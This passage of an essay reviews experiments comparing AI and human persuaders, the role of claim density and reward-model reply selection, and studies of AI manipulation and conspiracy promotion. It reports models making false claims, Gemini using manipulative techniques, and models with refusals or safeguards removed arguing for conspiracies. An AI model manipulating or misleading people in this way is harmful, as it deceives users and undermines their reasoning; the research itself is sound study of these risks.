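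The canvassers also persuaded strangers, moving opinions by 6.9 points more than the control conversation did, while AI moved them by nearly 13. Champion debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random members of the public, and AI led the champions by more than that.

AI still wouldn't win every time. Suppose that changes of opinion follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. The chance that a random conversation with AI moves someone further than a random conversation with a debater is then

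Φ(4.6 / (20 × √2)) ≈ 56%,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a certain value. Against random laypeople, the chance is about 61%. A lead like this would be worth a lot to a campaign with a million conversations, but someone watching one conversation of each kind could easily see the human do better.

The AI was given a tested strategy while the humans mostly used their own methods, but their choice of methods probably wasn't why they lost. In 71% of their conversations, the humans said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more or less persuasive than the ones that relied on information. The humans might still have done better if they could have presented as much information as the AI.

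### Coaching the debaters

Experts who have lost to a machine may improve once they can study it, as chess players have. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see what it would have written at important moments, and review their own past performance. Until then, nobody had told the debaters how persuasive they had been.

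After coaching, the debaters still trailed AI by 4.1 points. They had originally trailed by 6.0 points when compared only with the AI conversations in the same experiment, which makes 6.0 the right baseline rather than the 4.6 in the table. The gap therefore shrank by about a third. Coaching may have caused this, but the AI conversations also differed between the two experiments, and the second had no uncoached group for comparison. The coached debaters matched a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, which suggests that they lacked speed more than skill.

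### Whether any individual beat the AI

A group's average persuasiveness can hide exceptional individuals. If one debater in fifty were far more persuasive than AI, it would be wrong to say AI had surpassed human ability, even if the other forty-nine were much less persuasive. The researchers estimated how much individual persuaders differed within each group and concluded that none was more persuasive than the AI.

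Individuals differed little in how persuasive they were. Across the groups, the standard deviation of individual persuasiveness was about 0.7 points. For the elite debaters alone, the best estimate was zero, meaning that their results varied no more than would be expected by chance if they were all equally good. If the standard deviation were 0.7 points, a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations above average to make up a gap of 4.6 points.

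However, the debaters had only about 18 conversations each. With the same assumption about individual changes of opinion as before, one debater's average has a standard error of

20 / √18 ≈ 4.7 points,

which is about as large as AI's lead. One very talented debater would have been hard to distinguish from a lucky one. The evidence against a large group of hidden stars is strong, but the evidence against a single extraordinary persuader depends on the assumption that talent follows a bell curve. It may not, since people who are famous for their powers of persuasion are famous partly because they are so unusual.

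The results might also mean that a short typed conversation gives people little chance to use their talent for persuasion. Most people would expect a champion debater to be much more persuasive in person than an average member of the public. If the format hides most of that difference, it may also hide abilities that would let the best humans be more persuasive than an AI in other settings.

### Asking for money

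The fourth experiment measured donations rather than agreement with a policy. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The researchers chose this charity to suit the canvassers, since AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

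Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference between the Claude and canvasser groups has a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. More people gave something after talking to Claude, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. Claude was clearly better at this task, but the ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If Claude's lead was 14.7 pence at both ends of that range, it was between about two and eleven times as effective.

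Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This is evidence against the common assumption that people have the advantage in warmth even if machines argue better from facts. The ratings don't prove that empathy caused the donations, because people who have just decided to give money may remember the conversation more kindly.

The stakes were low. Participants gave part of a bonus that a researcher had just handed them, while AppcoUK's donors gave their own money, an average of about £36.50 each. An appeal that persuades people to give 20 pence may not persuade them to give £36.50, and people asked for a large amount have more reason to be suspicious.

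### Smaller leads and ties

AI's persuasive advantage can disappear when the human appears on video instead of typing. Metro's *Onderzoek*, a Dutch news report from July 2026, describes an experiment on immigration that it attributes to the University of Cambridge. Two groups talked to chatbots, one watched a video of a person, and one watched a neutral video. Both the chatbots and the person in the video changed people's opinions, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

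*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, which are probably the same research. Metro may have confused the journal's publisher, Cambridge University Press, with the university. Hedrih reports that chatbots were as persuasive as traditional methods but cost $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

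This result is compatible with AI's lead over the canvassers. A video can't answer questions, but its makers can prepare the best arguments in advance and re-record them as often as they like, whereas the canvassers had to think and type while a stranger waited. A small experiment can also miss a real difference of four or five points. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone who would replace all of a campaign's work with chatbots, because the alternative to a chatbot is often a good advertisement rather than a person typing.

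AI's lead is also small when both sides have to be brief. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different charity. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts and humans wrote the others, all within 280 characters. The human writers were students trained in behavioural science in one experiment and ordinary Americans with a financial incentive in the other. Readers could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

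In both experiments, GPT-4.5's posts raised significantly more money, but the absolute differences were small. There were only 10 cents to divide among six charities, which limited how large the differences could be. The human writers in both experiments were not professional fundraisers, so this doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is better than an expert copywriter. The results do suggest that AI can have a slight advantage even when it can't write more than its opponent. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion helped in one experiment. In the other, posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse, so a campaign with bad data might be better off not personalising.

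### How fair the contest was

The participants in Hackenburg's experiments had all volunteered to talk to someone for about £12 an hour. Many took part several times, which might have made them unusual, but AI was also more persuasive in their first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined. A more serious problem is that the experiments left out the hardest part of a canvasser's job, which is getting people to stay and talk. Most people walk away or close the door, and an experienced canvasser knows how to keep some of them there. The experiments didn't test this skill because participants were paid to stay. An AI that sends unwanted messages would also need a way to get people's attention.

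Typing also put the humans at a disadvantage. Debaters and canvassers mostly practise speaking, and they rely on tone of voice, timing and the other person's facial expressions, so we can't infer from a typed contest who would win in a courtroom. However, Hackenburg and colleagues mention research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which listening well on video calls didn't make people more persuasive. A human's voice and face may therefore help less than we would expect.

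The software made the humans slower than they needed to be. It blocked pasting, to stop them from using AI-written text, and didn't let them type while waiting for a reply. A professional who answers messages all day would have a file of prepared answers and could send one in seconds. Allowing this might have reduced AI's lead. But that professional would likely start pasting in AI-written answers too, and the study would then be comparing an AI working alone with an AI assisted by a person.

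All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend's advice about how to vote, or a doctor's about a vaccine, relies on trust built over years, and we can infer little from AI's lead over strangers about whether it could compete with such advice. There is a little evidence about trust built during a deception. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, reports on a simulation of "pig butchering", a fraud in which the criminal builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the humans and were more likely to do what it asked. But people who play scammers in an experiment may be less skilled than professional scammers.

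No salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part. Their work depends on persuasion at least as much as debating does, but a test that allows only words would leave out much of their influence, as it would have with Lyndon Johnson.

Other possible flaws seem less important. In two of the experiments, more people dropped out after talking to a human than after talking to an AI, which could have distorted the comparison. The researchers recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and AI was still more persuasive. Outsiders can check the statistics because the data is public, but they can't read most of what the AI wrote. The researchers published only 24 of the conversations, partly because transcripts with measured results could help someone train a more persuasive AI.

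### What "superhuman" can mean here

We usually call a chess program superhuman because it can beat the best human players. By a similar standard, the best language models are now superhuman at one kind of persuasion, short typed conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part. They did better on average than every group of experts that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and coaching didn't close the gap. Altman's 2023 prediction of superhuman persuasion has therefore come true for this kind of conversation.

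The comparison with chess is misleading in another way. A modern chess program almost never loses to a person, whereas an AI persuader would do worse than a champion debater in about four conversations out of ten. It also can't make someone agree with it. A person who starts at 30 on a 100-point agreement scale and moves by the average amount is still below 50, and so disagrees with the AI.

None of these experiments measured what Barnes called highly competent persuasion, which requires winning the trust of someone who knows that the AI may lie. The quiz came closest, because participants knew that their partner's input might be unhelpful. They followed Claude less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer.

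Bostrom's standard compares a machine with the people it is dealing with. By that standard, AI has a modest but real lead in typed conversation, and we don't know how it compares elsewhere. Ernest Davis's doubt about intelligence and power also has some support. The experts' skill gave them only a small advantage over the public, as we would expect if listeners' stubbornness limits how persuasive anyone can be. But AI's lead over the experts was larger than the experts' lead over the public, so human experts had not reached that limit.

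AI's lead over people is large enough to matter to anyone who employs staff to type persuasive messages. A charity could raise more money by using AI, and so could a gang of fraudsters, if the results carry over to their victims. The AI only has to be more persuasive than the staff they can afford to hire, even if a great orator could still outdo it.

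## What makes conversations with AI persuasive

According to Premise 3, AI is persuasive because of psychological skill, as a system that understands people can tailor what it says to each of them. AI's lead over debaters and canvassers fits this account, but an AI could also win because it can draw on more facts, it writes faster, or people react differently to a machine. If insight into the individual matters most, an AI given more information about its listener should be much more persuasive. Making an AI write briefly and slowly should eliminate its lead if knowledge and speed matter most.

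### Size, training and instructions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. The table shows how many points various changes added to the persuasive effect, on a 0–100 scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
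|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

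Larger models were more persuasive when their post-training was the same. The researchers could arrange this for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Commercial models come with different post-training, and among these the researchers found no reliable effect of size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, although the two are probably the same size. By the overall trend, a gain of 3.5 points from size alone would take

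10^(3.5/1.59) ≈ 160

times as much computing power. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two versions. But a developer can evidently make a model much more persuasive without making it any larger, and perhaps without meaning to.

The instructions are a better test of psychological insight. In each conversation, the model followed one of eight instructions. The most basic was to be as persuasive as possible, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. Two others came from research on how people persuade each other. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing means asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judgement. Both require more understanding of the listener than reciting facts does, and both did worse than the basic instruction. Language models may be bad at these techniques, so the result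 doesn't show that the techniques fail when skilled humans use them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten under other instructions.

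### How a reward model chooses replies

In ordinary post-training, a reward model is a second AI that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues built one that predicts how far a reply will change someone's opinion. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, having measured the participants' opinions before and after each one. Using this reward model doesn't change the persuading model, which writes at least 12 possible replies at every turn of a new conversation. The reward model scores them all, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score.

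How much this helps depends on how different the possible replies are and how well the reward model can judge them. Suppose that their true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with it. The best-scoring of 12 replies will then beat an average one by about

1.63 × r × s points,

because the highest of 12 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the middle. If s is 1 and r is 0.3, the gain is about half a point per reply. If the 12 replies are nearly identical, even a perfect reward model gains almost nothing.

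This may explain why the method added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones, whose replies probably vary less. The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a Llama model with only 8 billion connections rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without much money or computing power could build a highly persuasive model if it had the data to train a reward model.

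The reward model seems to have learned more than a preference for facts. It led open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The rest might come from better-chosen facts or better timing, which would be closer to the skill that premise 3 describes. But the 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions, and the claims that the reward model selected may be more persuasive than average.

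The team also had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this made no significant difference. Many of those conversations probably went well because the participant was easy to persuade, so there was little to learn from what the AI had said.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with imitation. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion connections in three stages. The first used text from conspiracy websites, because this stopped the model from refusing requests to be persuasive. In the second, the model learned to imitate arguments from a collection published by Anthropic. The third used preference optimisation, which took pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model directly to favour the one that had changed people's opinions much more.

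The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. On their scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.10 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.18 after the second stage and 0.19 after the third. The gain from the second stage was 0.30 standard deviations, while any gain from the third was too small to detect.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the *Science* experiments. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may be easier to improve than an ordinary chatbot, and writing a short text is different from holding a conversation. The third stage reused the data from the second, so the model may have had little left to learn from it. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study, and their planned analysis wrongly assumed that training would have the same effect whatever people's starting opinions were. Their finding about preference optimisation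 is weak evidence against reward models, which learned from far more conversations in the *Science* study.

### Slowing the AI down

If AI wins by delivering more information, it should lose its lead when it has to write like a human. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the contest with champion debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Over a whole conversation, AI wrote about 1,900 words and a coached debater fewer than 300. The amount of text a persuader produces in a given time is called its throughput.

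The researchers then made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep the reply to roughly the debaters' length. The models didn't follow word limits reliably, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average close to the debaters', lowering it for a model that had written too much.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal AI and tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants talked to the slowed AI for about as many turns as to the normal one, so the loss wasn't due to shorter conversations. They rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

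The slowed AI also made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. To see whether claims could explain persuasion more generally, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the persuasive effect in 13 conditions, which covered several AI models and groups of people. They fitted a line to the results and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the line) / (squared distances from the average).

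The line had an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, AI no longer had a clear advantage over humans.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against the idea that people just give in to long messages. AI also did not win by sounding more certain, since it used fewer emphatic words than the debaters and laypeople it competed against. In the earlier quiz, however, Claude's use of such words had seemed to explain part of its lead over paid human persuaders.

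### Why claim density is not proven to be the cause

The R² of 0.89 comes from only 13 data points. If we treat the conditions as independent, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.97. The line also fits well among humans alone, but there were only four groups of them. More importantly, the researchers didn't randomly assign how many claims each persuader made. A persuader who makes many claims probably also knows the subject well and can answer more objections, and either could explain why people change their minds.

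The test of the slowed AI doesn't settle this either, because the researchers shortened its messages and slowed its replies at the same time. They didn't test an AI that replied instantly in 50 words or one that took a minute and a half to send 300. The AI could have become less persuasive because its messages were shorter, because people had to wait, or both. Shorter messages also leave less room for good examples and friendly remarks, not just for facts.

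The debaters' results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the number they made by about 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the debaters. Perhaps the debaters used each claim better, or each extra claim adds less.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. To see how the last would work, suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being the right one. The chance of hitting it at least once is

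1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46% with 12 claims, and 1 − 0.95^37 ≈ 85% with 37.

On this account, an AI can make up for a lack of insight into the listener by making many points quickly. A good psychologist might guess that a listener opposes a new railway because of its noise, and talk about noise barriers. An AI can mention noise, cost, jobs, journey times and thirty other things without having to guess which one matters to the listener.

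### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the claims the models made in the *Science* experiments were accurate. An AI with web search rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Nearly everything that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The less persuasive August 2024 version made considerably fewer inaccurate claims. Reward models lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. More sophisticated models weren't always more accurate either, since GPT-4.5 made more false claims than the much older GPT-3.5.

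The falsehoods were probably a side effect rather than the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts about parking charges may run out of accurate ones and start giving false ones.

The researchers also estimated that using the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data would raise the persuasive effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect would be 26.1 points. The AI would make about 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, so a typical listener would hear nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

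People were very bad at noticing false claims. In the later contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were false, so differences in accuracy explained about 0.25% of the differences in suspicion. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and false and true claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

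Listeners penalise falsehoods they notice, as the quiz takers did with Claude, but few people can check a figure about asylum applications during a conversation. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so how much false information people hear depends a great deal on which model they talk to.

### Whether it helps to know the listener

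Personalisation should be the clearest sign of insight into the individual, but studies disagree about whether it makes AI more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which ChatGPT's messages were more persuasive when it adapted them to the reader's preferences. The debates with GPT-4 seemed to confirm this until Salvi and colleagues corrected their calculation.

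Other experiments have found little or no benefit from personalisation or dialogue. In one described by PsyPost (2026), an AI used people's demographic details to write them personalised political messages. Other participants debated the AI for six turns, or answered questions it asked in the style of a therapist's motivational interview. None of these approaches was much more persuasive than a single generic message. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 knew each reader's age, education, politics and most important value, yet its texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. They didn't test GPT-4 without this information, so we can't tell from their result whether the information helped or harmed.

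The *Science* experiments provide the most precise estimate of personalisation's effect, because they were so large. The researchers tried three methods: giving the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that came with nine demographic and political details, and giving the same kind of information to a reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point.

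We would expect only a small gain from personalisation if the same arguments work for most people. Suppose message A moves young people by 10 points and old people by 9, while message B does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone the same message moves people by 9.5 points on average, and sending each group the message that works better on it moves them by 10. Personalisation would gain much more if A moved young people by 15 points and old people by 4, and B did the reverse, but the effects of political arguments don't seem to vary that much from group to group.

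In a conversation, an AI can also tailor its arguments to someone to some extent without having information about them beforehand. Someone who objects to a tax because their mother couldn't afford it will usually say so, and the AI can then respond to that. This may be one reason why, in the *Science* experiments, conversations were about 3 to 3.6 points more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. However, the conversations also contained far more information than the messages, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from responding to the individual.

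All these studies used either a short questionnaire or a few facts about each person. They didn't test what an AI could do with someone's diary or two years of their private conversations. Personal information might help more in fraud or blackmail, where one fact about a person's debts could work better than any number of general arguments.

### Arguing less with a machine

People might also be more open to persuasion when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were chatting with either an AI or another person, but an AI told to change their minds wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

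Arguing matters because people who defend a position have to think of reasons for it, which strengthens their original view. Participants saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought its position was fixed. When the researchers told them that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. Tomaino explains that the AI also lost its advantage when participants received a single message they couldn't reply to. These results are good evidence for his account, since each change removed the supposed cause and the effect became smaller.

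People may also trust a machine's motives more than a person's. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to a message opposing their views if they thought it came from AI, which they considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. In the GPT-4 debates, participants who thought their opponent was an AI also agreed with it more. But FBK Magazine notes that participants may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had changed their minds and preferred to think a machine had persuaded them.

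Another study found that people can remain unswayed when an AI disagrees with them. In Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 Americans chose what to do about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but a challenge didn't make them significantly less confident. They also rated the AI that challenged them as more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions. People may care less about when to exercise than about whether to forgive a partner. The AI also gave them only one response, and Tomaino found no advantage for AI in one-way messages.

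People arguing less with AIs can't easily explain AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody told participants which partners were AIs. But participants may have guessed. They rated the slowed AI as 7.5 points more human-like than the normal one, so it might have lost some of its persuasiveness because people argued with it as they would with a person. An AI that sends 300 words at once also gives people more to read and perhaps less time to think of objections. If so, its effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, since opinions that people haven't thought through tend not to last. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of faster fading in a follow-up five to ten months later.

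### What moves people to act

The evidence about claims mainly concerns changes of opinion, and persuading people to act may require something different. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in the UK to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the share of people who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher after talking to a persuasive AI than after a conversation about something else.

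The researchers compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised the rate by 21.2 points, and starting with a small request and building up to a larger one raised it by 20.6. An AI that could combine all the strategies did best, raising it by 23.7. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and it changed opinions mainly among those who didn't. Someone who already wants to ban nuclear weapons doesn't need more information about them but may need a reason to sign now.

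Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was only 0.18, which was not significant. But with eight points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.79, so the two could still be strongly related. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation was 0.05, also with a wide interval. The better evidence that the two effects differ is that the information strategy clearly had the largest effect on one measure and had the smallest on the other.

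The petition results limit what claim density can explain. Getting supporters to act seems to depend more on practical prompting, and all eight strategies worked fairly well. But information can still help get people to act. Claude used facts about what each donation would achieve, which are different from general facts about a cause, and raised more money than the professional canvassers.

### Knowledge, speed and insight

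AI's measured lead in changing opinions therefore comes more from the first two premises than from the third. A model that has read about every subject can produce relevant claims on any of them faster than a person can type. Deep insight into the individual has added little in the experiments so far. A propagandist with no personal data would keep most of AI's advantage, so protecting people's privacy wouldn't remove it.

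Throughput doesn't explain all of AI's skill, however. Even at human speed and length, AI matched the coached debaters. To do that in about 50 words at a time, it had to choose good arguments and answer what people said, which requires some understanding of both. The argument's supporters can fairly call this expert-level persuasion. But AI's advantage over the experts seems to come more from wide knowledge and the ability to write 300 words in a second than from exceptional psychological insight.

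## Persuasion, manipulation and the evidence that AI systems manipulate

Premise 4 is that someone will use AI's persuasive skills against people's interests, or that an AI system will do so itself. Contests with debaters and canvassers can't show whether this is true, because an AI that raises money for Save the Children with accurate facts may be very persuasive without manipulating anyone. Testing the premise requires a way to tell manipulation from other influence, and evidence about whether AI systems manipulate people, when told to or unasked.

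### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, in which the manipulator deliberately steers someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls this the most influential view in the field, but gives guilt trips as a counterexample. A mother who tells her son not to worry, she'll be fine alone at Christmas, is being manipulative even though he knows exactly what she is doing.

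Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list four things to check when an AI system influences people:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people in this way would earn the system more reward in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will serve some objective. This doesn't require consciousness.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
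- **Harm:** whether people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine incentive, intent, harm and covertness into a single definition, because each causes trouble. A program that teaches mathematics has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. A system that tries something harmful once, by chance, during training has an incentive but no intent. Harm depends on contested values, since people disagree about whether a shift to the left or right leaves a voter worse off. Carroll and colleagues do think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it and don't accept it. The guilt trip is a problem for this view too, because the son knows about the influence but isn't coerced, as he is free to stay at home.

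El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) look instead at how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* adopts their account, in which rational persuasion gives people reasons to weigh for themselves, while manipulation gets around or weakens their reasoning, for instance by misrepresenting the facts. On this account, manipulation is harmful in itself, even when it fails, and any bad decision that follows is a further harm. Guilt trips count as manipulation even when the target notices them. Deciding when a message weakens someone's reasoning is difficult. A photograph of a smoker's diseased lung gives most smokers no new information and works by frightening them, but few people would call it manipulative.

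### Three hard cases

A voter who asks an AI about a new railway might get thirty accurate facts, all against it. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. The facts are true, but together they mislead. On the hidden-influence account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the voter knows that the AI is taking sides. A barrister's closing speech is just as one-sided, but people accept it because they know that barristers argue for one side. The process-based account gives a similar answer, since a selection of facts misrepresents the evidence only if it is presented as balanced. This case matters because AI's persuasive advantage seems to come largely from making many claims.

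The second case is a tutor program that praises weak essays because students who get praise come back. The incentive is clear, the student doesn't know why the praise is so generous, and the harm will show in the exam results. But nobody may have intended this, in which case it isn't manipulation according to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. The process-based account also describes manipulation as deliberate. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's less strict view that a manipulator need only pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. That would cover a company that rewarded its tutor program for return visits and never checked how it got them.

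In the third case, a chatbot talks someone out of believing that the moon landing was faked by rapidly making confident claims that the person can't check. The same method could persuade someone else that it was faked. If only outcomes mattered, the first conversation would be fine and the second would not, but if the process matters, both must be judged by whether the chatbot chose its claims honestly. People are very bad at judging that during a conversation, so someone who is being manipulated can have the same experience as someone who is being well informed.

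### What happens when a model has instructions to manipulate

The largest study to apply the process-based account is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of cards, and answered again.

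Both versions of Gemini had a concealed goal, such as moving people into the riskier fund. The researchers told one version to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone or make things up. The cards were also one-sided, so the study does not compare Gemini with neutral information.

The table covers people who initially disagreed with the side that Gemini or the cards took. It shows how many of them switched to that side, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

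| Subject | One-sided cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The study reports its results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched and 175 didn't after talking to the version told to manipulate, while 153 switched and 282 didn't after reading the cards:

(327 / 175) / (153 / 282) ≈ 3.4.

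The researchers also measured what people were willing to do. In the finance experiments, 62% of participants who talked to the version of Gemini told to manipulate staked part of a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards instead. In the policy experiments, about 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of card readers, but donations did not rise significantly. In the health experiments, neither measure of action changed significantly. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable about health.

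These figures measure efficacy, meaning how often Gemini changed what people thought or did. Another AI model measured propensity by searching Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative techniques, including false promises, false urgency, and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini didn't. But 49% of people switched with those instructions and 46% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

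The instructions did help Gemini strengthen existing preferences in finance and reverse them in health. The researchers didn't count techniques in those conversations, so we can't tell whether the techniques caused these effects.

Some techniques may have been counterproductive. People were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded when it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But Gemini might have appealed to guilt mainly when it was already failing to persuade, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The counts of these techniques are also approximate, because the AI that identified them was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones.

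The 8.8% rate isn't good evidence that Gemini manipulates people of its own accord, because the model still had a side to argue for and a reason to conceal it. The researchers also ran conversations with simulated participants. Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies when told to, 22.3% when it only had a goal, and 1.9% when its task was just to help the participant decide. So most of the manipulation came from giving the model an aim that the other person didn't share, as salespeople normally have.

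Results from one country may not apply in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on health and policy, but their existing views strengthened less often.

### Into and out of conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories have tested the third hard case almost exactly. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could also increase belief. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it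 from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
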